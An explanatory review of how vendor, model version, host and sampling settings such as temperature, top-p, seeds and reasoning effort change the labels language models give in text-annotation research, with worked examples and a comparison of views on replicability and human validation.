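# How the choice of vendor and sampling settings affects measurements made with language models

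## How a language model produces a label, and what a researcher can set

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and estimates which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers also use them to sort texts in bulk. A researcher sends the model a speech, a press release or an interview answer, along with instructions, and the model returns a category or a score, called a label or annotation. Researchers then count the labels, compare them between groups and use them in regressions, as they did earlier with labels from human coders. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) lists business strategy studies that used models to rate start-up pitches, to code sustainability claims in crowdfunding campaigns and to score how scientifically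 founders make decisions.

Models from different companies may label the same speech differently, and so may the same model under different settings. Two studies of the same texts can therefore reach different findings. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, show with three datasets that the choice of measure can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient.

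### One text, step by step

A researcher might want to know how often politicians speak negatively about their opponents. The codebook, a document that defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases, has two labels, "negative" and "other". One of the texts reads, "The minister has at last published the hospital plan, two years after she promised it." A human coder might hesitate over which label to choose.

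The researcher first assembles the input. Camuffo and colleagues write it as a single string:

s = concat(r, k, p, x, options(Y))

Here r is the scoring rubric, k the context (for example, a role for the model to take), p the prompt that names the concept and the format of the answer, x the text and Y the set of allowed labels. Only x changes from one text to the next. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a script for such prompts that lists, for each category, signs that a text belongs to it and signs that the text does not. The script ends with a request for a JSON object (a short machine-readable record) with one field for the label and one for confidence.

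Software then splits the input into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and it computes a score, called the logit, for each as the possible next token. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare this to a very large logistic regression. An ordinary logistic regression weighs a few predictors that the researcher chose, whereas a language model computes thousands of features from the input and has separate learned weights on them for each token in the vocabulary. The logit zᵢ of token i is essentially the weighted sum of these features.

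Scores can be negative and do not add up to one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses an example with four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials of these scores are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to about 19.1. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

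The decoder, the part of the software that picks a token, either takes the most likely one (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the input, and the model computes scores for the next position. This repeats until the answer is complete. A one-word label may take a single pass, while a JSON object may take a dozen or more.

The last step is a rule that maps the output to a label. The rule usually just takes the value in the label field, but the researcher also has to decide what to do with a broken record, a refusal, or an answer that is not in the codebook, such as "mildly negative". Retrying, dropping the text, and counting it as "other" give three different datasets. Fang and colleagues point out that even a well-formed answer is only a likely continuation of the prompt, so it may not be the correct label.

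### Temperature

Temperature, or T, divides the scores before the softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Since exp(zᵢ/T) is exp(zᵢ) raised to the power 1/T, the formula can do without the scores and start from the original probabilities:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides the results by their total so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower one sharpens it, and a higher one flattens it.

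Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "negative" and 0.4 to "other" for the hospital statement, and that each label is a single token. At T = 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling them gives "negative" a probability of 0.69. At T = 0.2 the power is 5 and the probability of "negative" rises to 0.88, while greedy decoding picks "negative" every time.

| Setting | Probability of "negative" | Chance that two independent draws match |
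|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| T = 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 |

Temperature hardly matters for a clear-cut text. If the model gives one label a probability of 0.99, two draws at T = 1 match about 98% of the time. On borderline texts, temperature can also change the total for each label. If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.6 for each of 100 statements, sampling at T = 1 produces about 60 negative labels, while greedy decoding produces 100. How often real labelling tasks resemble this example has to be measured.

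A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts the value switches to greedy or nearly greedy decoding, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. If two tokens tie for the highest score, greedy decoding typically takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary.

### Top-p

Top-p removes the least probable tokens before sampling. The decoder sorts the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the smallest set from the top whose probabilities sum to at least p, sets the other probabilities to zero and rescales the remaining ones to sum to 1.

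Suppose the codebook instead has three labels, "negative", "neutral" and "positive", with probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and p is 0.9. The probability of "negative" is below 0.9, but adding "neutral" brings the total to 0.95, so the decoder keeps those two and drops "positive". It then divides their probabilities by 0.95, which gives 0.63 for "negative" and 0.37 for "neutral".

The two settings interact because temperature changes the probabilities that determine the size of the set. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) notes that the top-p set grows as temperature rises, unless the software applies temperature after choosing the set. In the three-label example, a temperature of 2 turns the probabilities into 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14. The first two now sum to only 0.86, so "positive" stays in the set, whereas it would still drop out if temperature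 were applied last.

Low temperatures have the reverse effect. At T = 0.2, "negative" has a probability of 0.94, which exceeds the threshold of 0.9, so top-p sampling removes every other label. The chance of drawing another label would be 6 per cent with temperature 0.2 alone and 37 per cent with top-p 0.9 alone, but it is zero when the two are combined. A study that reports only one of these settings has therefore not specified the distribution its labels were drawn from.

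### The seed

Computers make random draws with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number, the seed. For each token, the generator produces a number u between 0 and 1. If "negative" has probability 0.6 and "other" has 0.4, a u below 0.6 gives "negative" and any other u gives "other". The same seed produces the same series of numbers, so if the probabilities also stay the same, the labels repeat, even at a high temperature.

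A seed does not fix the probabilities themselves. If a change in the hardware moves a probability from 0.600 to 0.599 and u is 0.5995, the label flips. Companies that run models for others therefore offer the seed without guaranteeing identical results. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the result as "(mostly) deterministic". OpenAI also returns a code, the system fingerprint, which changes when the company alters the numerical set-up of its servers, perhaps a few times a year. Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud, gives no guarantee either. In the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in Chat Completions, one of its interfaces.

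### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, produce a stretch of reasoning before the answer. OpenAI puts its length at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and does not show them to the user. The decoder picks these tokens one after another, and each becomes part of the input for the next, so the label depends on the path the reasoning took:

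P(label) = Σ P(path) × P(label given path)

The sum runs over all possible paths. Suppose half of the paths for the hospital statement treat "at last" as a reproach and end with a probability of 0.98 on "negative", while the other half treat the statement as plain news and end with 0.10. The overall probability of "negative" is then 0.54. The label looks close to certain at the end of any single path, but the next run may still return a different label. Choosing the final token greedily would do little to reduce this variation, because it arises earlier, when the path is generated.

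Vendors have also withdrawn the sampling settings from many of these models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless the reasoning effort is "none". The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept that value, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit both settings, and users cannot turn off reasoning in these models. According to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google's guide says that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature and top-p and that later generations will reject them. A researcher whose old script sends temperature 0 to either of those Gemini models still gets labels back, and may report a setting that had no effect.

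The researcher can set the reasoning effort on such models. OpenAI's settings range from "none" or "low" up to "max", depending on the model. Anthropic sets the default to medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2, so a script that doesn't specify effort runs one level higher when the researcher switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2.

The limit on output length also matters because reasoning counts towards it. A model can reach the limit before it produces any visible output, which leaves the text it was given without a label. OpenAI advises leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. Its models reason at greater length on harder tasks, so with a tight limit the difficult texts would probably be the first to go unlabelled, leaving an easier sample than the researcher meant to study.

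### Vendor, model, version and host

Researchers who write only "we used Claude" or "we used GPT" leave out which model and version they used. The vendor is the company that develops a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A vendor sells several models at a time, which differ in size, price and the settings they accept. A model can also have several versions. OpenAI, for example, lists both "gpt-5.1" and the dated "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13", and plans to shut both down on 1 April 2027. Some names point to the newest version. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI updates the version behind names containing "latest" without notice, so a two-month study that uses such a name may use two versions without any change in its code.

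The host is the company or machine that runs the model and answers the request, and it is not always the vendor. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, is available from Anthropic and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hosts can handle sampling settings differently. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many vendors, ignores temperature and top-p for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, whereas Anthropic's own interface returns an error for some values of these settings on Claude Fable 5.2. Hosts also publish their own retirement dates. Amazon will keep Claude Opus 4.7 until at least 16 April 2027, a year after its launch, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* page. Two hosts may also run the same model on different hardware and software, which can shift the probabilities slightly.

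Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so researchers can run it themselves, keep the exact version for as long as the files last, and control the sampling settings directly. A vendor can withdraw a closed model, and its default settings can disappear with it. In a Google developer forum post, *Need default temperature/top_p/top_k values for gemini-pro-vision model*, someone who wanted to repeat earlier experiments asked other users for the default settings of a model that Google had already withdrawn.

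A configuration consists of the model, its version, the host, the prompt, the sampling settings (or reasoning effort) and the rule that turns output into a label. A run is one complete pass over the texts with a fixed configuration.

### Comparing two sets of labels

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, who build on earlier work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, distinguish replicability from robustness. A study is replicable if a second researcher gets the same results with the same texts, code and model, and robust if the results hold on the same texts with another reasonable model, version or prompt. (Some disciplines call replicability "reproducibility".) A study can have either property without the other. For example, an open-weight model under greedy decoding on a single machine may return the same labels every time, while a model from another vendor returns different labels for a fifth of the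 texts.

Four measures express how close two sets of labels are:

- Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model's label matches a reference label, usually from human coders who have labelled a subset of the texts, the validation sample.
- Pairwise agreement is the share of texts that receive the same label from two models, or from two runs of one model.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for chance, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect if both sides assigned labels independently at their own usual rates.
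- Rank correlation, for scores rather than categories, measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how similarly two sets of scores order the texts.

Kappa matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two models each label 10 of 100 statements as negative and agree on 90 overall. They both label only five of the same statements as negative. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82 statements, so kappa is only 0.44. The last three measures show how accurate the labels are only if one of the two sets is the reference, because two models can agree on every text and make the same mistakes.

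### From labels to an estimate

Researchers usually want a downstream estimate, a figure computed from all the labels, such as a share, a difference between groups or a regression coefficient. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 statements from each of two parties, and the first configuration labels 320 of party A's statements and 270 of party B's as negative. Party A is then more negative by 5 percentage points. A second configuration returns the same labels except on 60 of party B's statements, dry remarks like the one about the hospital plan, which it labels "negative" instead of "other". Party B now has 330 negative statements and is more negative than party A by 1 percentage point, although the two sets of labels agree on 97 per cent of the statements.

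## Four views of what the variation means for research

Changing the configuration can reverse a finding, and researchers have responded to this problem in four ways. Some want every study to use a model that others can store and run again. Some consider the variation small by the standards of human coding. Others treat each label as one draw from a distribution and want studies to report that distribution. A fourth group argues that only labels from human readers can show whether an estimate is right.

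### Fixing the instrument

The political scientist Arthur Spirling argued in 2023 for using open-weight models in research, and Barrie, Palmer and Spirling developed the case a year later. They start from the usual check on a quantitative study, in which a second researcher regenerates the results from the author's data and code. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera summarise the argument as two questions about any method of coding text. Can someone else regenerate the results exactly, and do the results depend on access to one particular tool?

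Crowdsourcing, in which many paid online workers label the same texts, cannot be repeated exactly because nobody can hire the same workers again, but the combined labels of different crowds come close to expert judgement. Nobody can exactly regenerate a closed commercial model's output either, and researchers cannot rely on getting similar results later because the vendor can change or withdraw the model.

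Suppose a published study reports 320 negative statements and a second researcher, using the same code, finds 290. The author may have made a mistake, the vendor may have updated the model, or the random draws may have come out differently. Once the vendor has withdrawn the model, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Running a stored copy of the model at a low temperature rules out an update and most of the randomness, so a gap of 30 statements would point to an error that someone can find.

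Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, advises researchers to use one model version throughout a project, document it, make sure it will remain available and, if possible, run it on their own machines. He adds two reasons unrelated to reproducing results: OpenAI does not disclose its models' training data, and researchers should not send confidential texts to those models. In psychology, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, likewise call for prioritizing open models and standardizing reporting.

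Following the advice can reduce performance. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in a March talk titled *No Big Deal*, counted four new versions of ChatGPT since July 2024. They described a trade-off between the transparency of open models and the performance of proprietary ones, and asked whether researchers always need the state of the art. Törnberg accepts that a complex task may be too hard for a small open model, so a researcher may have to use a proprietary one.

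The standard advice to use open weights and a temperature of 0 may also not be enough. Higton, Tucker and Barrie show in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* that it falls short when requests go through OpenRouter, which can send them to different hosts. Barrie also co-wrote the 2024 case for replicable models, and this finding refines that position by adding that researchers have to fix the host as well as the model.

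### Comparing the variation with human disagreement

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, compare the variation with the inconsistency researchers already accept. Human coders disagree about the same sentence, and researchers in finance and accounting had trouble reproducing results long before they used language models. Wang and Wang cite Pérignon and colleagues, who could precisely reproduce only 52 per cent of finance results even with the original code and documentation. A method that returns the same label on nearly every run would therefore be an improvement, even if it never becomes perfectly repeatable.

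Wang and Wang find that a model's repeated classifications agree with each other more than different experts' classifications do, and that the remaining variation rarely affects statistical conclusions. Their explanation is that a model separates categories more consistently than a group of people does. One expert may read a cautious profit forecast as bad news and another as neutral, while the model may classify it the same way every time, however ambiguous it is.

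As an easy remedy, they propose repeating the task three to five times and taking the most common label, or the average if the output is a number. If each run independently returns a text's usual label 90% of the time, the majority of five runs returns it about 99% of the time.

Wang and Wang also discuss a form of misconduct they call "G-hacking", in which a researcher runs a model several times and reports only the run that supports the hypothesis. If the runs barely differ, the researcher gains little by choosing among them, so they consider the risk low for most finance and accounting applications.

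*Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) offers some support from another field. Economists who study bargaining or cooperation often pay research assistants to code the messages that participants send each other. Baranski and colleagues propose a reliability standard for using a model to do this work, and find that model coding meets it on data from three published articles.

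Whether models seem more consistent than people depends on which sources of variation a researcher compares. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera criticise Barrie, Palmer and Spirling for comparing several different models with a single pool of crowd workers, which makes the human side look steadier than it might otherwise be. They want researchers to match the sources of variation on both sides. By that standard, Wang and Wang's comparison favours the models, because it sets repeated runs of one model against disagreement between different people. The closer match for several experts would be several models. Wang and Wang's argument is strong on variation between runs, but all three of their models came from OpenAI, so it doesn't settle what happens when a researcher changes vendor.

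### Treating a label as a draw

In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) list four reasons the same request can return different labels: deliberate sampling, silent updates to the model, numerical rounding, and expert routing, in which a model with many sub-networks sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the first. Running an open-weight model locally gives more control, but the result still depends on the complete hardware and software set-up. Coqueret and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat outputs as draws from a distribution rather than as fixed measurements.

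If that is right, a researcher cannot tell from a single run whether its result was typical. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want to extend an existing habit in text analysis to models such as GPT or Llama. Researchers who train RoBERTa, a smaller and older kind of language model, on their own labelled texts know that its measured performance depends on which texts they set aside for testing. One split may give a score of 0.81 and another 0.9, so they recommend testing on many splits and reporting the mean and standard deviation. With GPT or Llama, the researcher would run the task repeatedly and report the centre and spread of the performance scores and of the regression coefficients.

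Under Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's standard, a replication succeeds if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original mean, even if individual labels differ. Suppose a study finds that party A is more negative by 5.0 percentage points on average over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With that margin, a replication succeeds if it finds a difference between 4.2 and 5.8 points.

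Camuffo and colleagues extend the idea beyond repeated runs. They call the model a "stochastic instrument" and treat it as a synthetic coder. Content analysts have long asked several people to code the same texts and measured how well the coders agree. Camuffo and colleagues want researchers to do the same with models, prompts and repeated samples, and to decide beforehand how many of each to use. Three models, three wordings of the prompt and five samples of each combination would give 45 labels per text. The researcher can then see whether a text's label changes mostly with the model, with the wording or from one sample to the next.

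The idea is easiest to defend for repeated runs, because a fixed configuration has a definite distribution and more runs estimate it more precisely. Models have no such natural population. A researcher who samples two models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic will get a different spread from one who samples three open-weight models, and the data can't establish which mix is correct. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, ask what anyone has learned if 60 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt suggest a positive relationship and 40 per cent a negative one.

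### Checking against human labels

Ludwig and colleagues, who work in econometrics, begin with the estimate the researcher would have got by reading and labelling every text. The model's labels replace that reading. Using them does no harm if their errors are unrelated to what the researcher is studying, but a high accuracy score doesn't establish this. In the party example, the result reversed because all the changed labels involved one party.

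They also prove a more general result. A guarantee that a model's labels are never far from the correct ones limits how wrong an estimate can be, but the errors can still correlate with the variables in a particular regression. Researchers can safely ignore how the model works, for any question and any texts, only if its labels match the existing measurement on every text. They think no current model justifies that assumption, so researchers need a validation sample.

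Ludwig and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat different prompts or models as independent sources whose errors cancel out. They note that the labels one model produces under different prompts are correlated, and that different models learn from overlapping data, so several models may make the same mistake.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by defining the concept as whatever a particular model returns for a particular prompt. The labels are then correct by definition, but the study is about the model rather than about politics or the economy. Ludwig and colleagues ask whether researchers should revisit every paper that used GPT-5 when GPT-6 is released.

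If researchers use a validation sample to correct each model's labels against the same human measurement, every model and prompt estimates the same quantity, though a poor model gives a less precise estimate. Egami and colleagues developed one such correction, design-based supervised learning, in 2023. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera explain that it requires researchers to hand-code a random subset of texts in which each text had a known chance of selection. The method is not valid if they hand-code only the most recent or the easiest texts.

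Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, focus on the number of choices a researcher makes before any label exists. They borrow the image of a "garden of forking paths", in which each defensible choice leads towards a different result. They use "LLM hacking" for any case in which a reasonable configuration leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it, and they define two quantities:

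- The risk is the probability that a configuration picked at random from the reasonable ones leads to a wrong conclusion. If six of 20 equally likely configurations do so, the risk is 30 per cent.
- A particular wrong conclusion is feasible if at least one reasonable configuration produces it.

The risk applies to honest researchers, while feasibility matters for someone looking for a particular answer. Baumann and colleagues distinguish this problem from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant, because here the choices shape the data themselves. The two problems add to each other. They report that wrong conclusions are common even with strong models, and that human labels are crucial for protecting against false positives.

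Human labels also have limits. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera worry that if they are always needed, it is unclear what the model contributes, since the precision of the corrected estimate depends heavily on a human sample that is often small. Baumann and colleagues find that corrections reduce false positives but increase the number of missed effects. Ludwig and colleagues reply to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's worry that combining a small human sample with a sufficiently accurate model gives a more precise estimate than the human labels would alone.

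A harder problem is that the correction can be no better than the human measurement it relies on. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used benchmark datasets that found errors in at least 3.3 per cent of the labels on average. Törnberg tells researchers not to treat their coders as ground truth, because the model's interpretation may sometimes be better. Ludwig and colleagues accept that some concepts have no agreed correct label. In such cases, they advise studying where the model and the experts differ, which helps to clarify the concept.

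### Where the views agree

These positions overlap a good deal, and a single study can follow all of them by using stored open-weight models, running each several times under several prompts, and correcting the result with human labels. Törnberg recommends checking results with several models as well as keeping one fixed. He also wrote *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* with Barrie (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2024), on how labels change when a researcher rewords the prompt. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera favour open-weight models and then apply Egami and colleagues' correction, because a perfectly stable measure can still be wrong. Camuffo and colleagues see their sampling as a way to reduce variation during measurement, before validation corrects the remaining bias.

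*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) connects the desire for a fixed instrument with the desire for results that hold when the model changes. It defines "robust reproducibility" as the ability to reproduce labels after the original model becomes unavailable. By this standard, a study can use a commercial model if it shows that another model could reproduce its labels.

The four views differ on how to interpret a replication that comes close without matching. Suppose a second researcher reruns the party study and finds a gap of 4.6 points instead of 5.0. Someone committed to exact replication would look for the cause of the difference. The change would hardly matter by Wang and Wang's reasoning, because party A is still more negative. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would need to know how much the original runs varied. Ludwig and colleagues would not treat the closeness of the two figures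 as evidence that either is right.

### The disputed questions

Five factual questions decide how much weight each position deserves.

1. Do temperature and top-p change the labels enough to matter? If they hardly do, a low temperature is harmless advice that solves little. If they do, it makes the labels more repeatable but also hides how close the model was to choosing another label.
2. Can a researcher repeat a request exactly? The case for a fixed instrument is strongest if a stored model returns identical labels. Coqueret and colleagues say that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a vendor's interface and conditional on the whole set-up elsewhere.
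3. Do models from different vendors measure the same thing? If they make different mistakes, a finding may depend on the vendor. If they make the same ones, switching vendors changes little, but their agreement is also weak evidence that the labels are correct.
4. How often does a finding change? Wang and Wang's answer is rarely, and Baumann and colleagues' is often. They vary different things, however: Wang and Wang repeat identical requests, while Baumann and colleagues change the model and the prompt. Both could be right.
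5. Does averaging repair the estimate, or does that take human labels? Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from draw to draw and leaves those that all the draws share. The answer therefore depends on how much of the error is shared, and on how many texts people would have to label to remove it.

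## Whether temperature and top-p change the labels

Temperature changes labels only on texts where the model is uncertain, and most collections mix clear-cut texts with borderline ones. The table compares two sets of 1,000 texts. In the first set, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 on every text. In the second, mixed set, that probability is 0.99 on 450 texts, 0.01 on another 450, and 0.6 on the 100 borderline texts.

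| Setting | All texts at 0.6: positives | Agreement between two runs | Mixed set: positives | Agreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1,000 | 100% | 550 | 100% |
| T = 0.2 | 884 | 79% | 538 | 98% |
| T = 1 | 600 | 52% | 510 | 93% |

In the mixed set, switching from T = 1 to greedy decoding raises the share of positives from 51% to 55%. The whole increase comes from the 100 borderline texts, which all lean towards "positive". If 50 of them leaned the other way, the changes would cancel and the share would be 50% at every temperature, but two runs would still agree just as often. A researcher therefore can't tell from the agreement between runs whether temperature has changed the share.

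The setting that labels the most texts correctly does not always give the most accurate estimate of a share. Suppose the model's probabilities are calibrated, so that a label with a probability of 0.6 is correct 60% of the time. The mixed set then contains 510 texts that are actually positive, which is also the average count at T = 1. Greedy decoding overstates the count by 40. It still labels more texts correctly (95.1% against 93.4%), because the more likely label is the better guess for any single text. Someone searching for particular speeches would want greedy decoding, while someone estimating a share might do better with sampling. This holds only if the model is calibrated, which a researcher needs human labels to check.

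### Early experiments

Researchers began testing temperature soon after they started using chatbots to label data. *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) reviews twelve studies, some of which did not report the temperature. Two of them, one by Törnberg and one by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, compared temperatures of 0.2 and 1. Both found that the lower setting made labels more consistent without making them less accurate.

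*Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2024) extended the second of these studies to an open-weight model. It used four datasets with 9,777 texts: two of tweets about content moderation, one of tweets by members of the US Congress, and one of newspaper articles. The eleven tasks ranged from deciding whether a text was relevant to choosing among fourteen ways of framing a policy. GPT-3.5 and HuggingChat, a free chatbot that ran on Meta's LLaMA-1, labelled the texts twice at their default temperature and twice at 0.2.

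| Model and prompt | Agreement at default temperature | Agreement at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples in the prompt | 91.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 92.3% | 95.4% |
| HuggingChat, no examples | 46.7% | 84.8% |
| HuggingChat, with examples | 47.1% | 83.1% |

The default temperature was 1 for GPT-3.5 and 0.9 for HuggingChat. The choice of model mattered more than the temperature here, since HuggingChat at 0.2 was still less consistent than GPT-3.5 at 1.

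Accuracy fell at the lower temperature on only one task, which asked whether tweets from 2020 and 2021 were relevant. HuggingChat's accuracy rose sharply on some tasks, from 53.7% to 70.7% for the stance of tweets and from 56.6% to 72.3% for the relevance of news articles. Alizadeh and colleagues measured accuracy only on texts to which two trained students had given the same label, which excludes many of the texts that people find ambiguous. If the model's labels are also less certain for those texts, the comparison would understate how much temperature affects accuracy on the full collection.

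Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, reached a different result with GPT-4. They repeated 27 labelling tasks from published social science articles and varied the temperature on seven of them. They measured performance with F1, which combines the proportion of the model's positive labels that are correct with the proportion of actual positives that the model finds. They saw no clear relationship between temperature and F1, and concluded that temperature plays no significant role in performance.

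The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. In the mixed set above, with a calibrated model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises agreement between runs from 93.4% to 97.9%, which is close to what happened with GPT-3.5. Accuracy rises only from 93.4% to 94.9%, or about four more correct labels in a test of 300 texts, and chance could easily hide a gain that small. The gain is even smaller if the model's preferred label is wrong on many of the borderline texts, because sampling then corrects some mistakes as it introduces others. HuggingChat's large gains fit the same explanation, because its two runs disagreed on more than half of the texts at the default temperature, so it made far more random mistakes that a lower temperature could remove.

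In *Scaling Technology Acceptance Analysis with Large Language Model (LLM) Annotation Systems*, Smolinski, Januszewicz and Winiarski (2024) show that repeated ratings can vary much more for some texts than for others. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 15 Amazon reviews of refurbished iPhones, 50 times each. The ratings covered four attitudes, such as how easy to use the buyer expected the phone to be, on a scale from 1 to 5, with 0 for no information. For ease of use, GPT-4 gave three of the reviews the same rating in all 50 runs. On another review, its most common rating appeared in only 34% of runs, and the ratings spanned four points. Smolinski and colleagues also report that lowering the temperature made the ratings more consistent.

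All these experiments used models that are now several generations old. They compared accuracy, F1 and agreement, so they do not show how much temperature changed the measured shares. The size of the effect on a newer model depends on how many texts are borderline for that model. If the model still accepts a temperature setting, a researcher can measure the effect by labelling a few hundred texts twice at T = 1 and once with greedy decoding, then comparing the individual labels and the totals.

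### The effect of top-p

With two labels of one token each, a top-p of 0.9 removes the less likely label whenever the other has a probability of at least 0.9. If neither label reaches 0.9, both can still be sampled with their original probabilities. This setting therefore makes the labels of clear texts repeatable but leaves those of borderline texts as variable as before.

With a top-p of 0.9 at T = 1, the 900 clear texts in the mixed set get the same label every time. Agreement between runs rises from 93% to 95%, and the expected number of positives stays at 510. A temperature of 0.2 raises agreement to 98% but adds 28 expected positives. Top-p can thus remove unlikely labels without pushing the borderline texts towards one side, but most of the disagreement between runs remains.

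On a two-label task, setting top-p to 0.5 or below is equivalent to greedy decoding, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.5. A top-p near 1 has almost no effect. For example, AWS's *Request and Response*, which documents older Claude models on Amazon's cloud, gives a default of 0.999, so the excluded tokens have a combined probability of at most 0.001. AWS advises users to change either temperature or top-p, but not both.

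These results come from the formula. The experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues and by Pangakis and Wolken compared temperatures, not top-p values, so they don't show how top-p affects labels in practice.

### Which models still accept the settings

Vendors have withdrawn control over temperature and top-p in stages. In 2025, Anthropic told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set one or the other, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, returns an error if a request sets either to anything but the default, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026).

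The table covers more recent models. One of its sources is LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to models from many vendors.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning effort "none" | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Any value other than the default returns an error | LiteLLM |
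| Claude Fable 5.2 | Developers should omit them; some values return an error | Anthropic |
| Claude 5 Sonnet, through OpenRouter | Ignored | OpenRouter |
| Latest Gemini models | Ignored | Google |

OpenAI's guide does not name the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google refers only to "the latest Gemini models", without saying whether that includes Gemini 4. A researcher who plans to use either model should check its documentation or send a test request with an extreme temperature. An error would show that the model rejects the setting. If the request succeeds, the researcher can compare repeated labels for a few borderline texts at a high and a low temperature. If the labels vary equally at both, the host is probably ignoring the setting.

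Google's documentation on sampling settings can be inconsistent. *Content generation parameters*, written for users of its cloud, contains a sample request to Gemini 3.5 Flash with a temperature of 0, a top-p of 0.95 and a seed of 5, but the latest Gemini models would ignore the temperature and top-p. Even on a model that accepts both, the top-p value would be redundant, because greedy decoding at a temperature of 0 already limits the choice to one token.

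Token probabilities, which would show a researcher whether a label had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, are also becoming harder to get. OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for them whenever reasoning is on. In 2025, Google's cloud offered the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each step. It also accepted a seed, but Google promised only to try to return the same response for the same seed.

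Switching off reasoning makes the sampling settings available again on OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 models. Anthropic lets users switch off reasoning on Claude Opus 5, but it lists the same restrictions on sampling settings for that model as for Claude Fable 5.2, which always reasons. Anthropic's restrictions therefore do not seem to depend on whether the model is reasoning.

### Reasoning effort

On a model that always reasons, the effort level changes how much the model reasons before it answers but does not remove the random draws, so it cannot replace temperature. A temperature setting for the final token would not help much either. In the earlier example of the hospital statement, two runs would agree 50.3% of the time if the decoder sampled that token and 50% if it chose it greedily.

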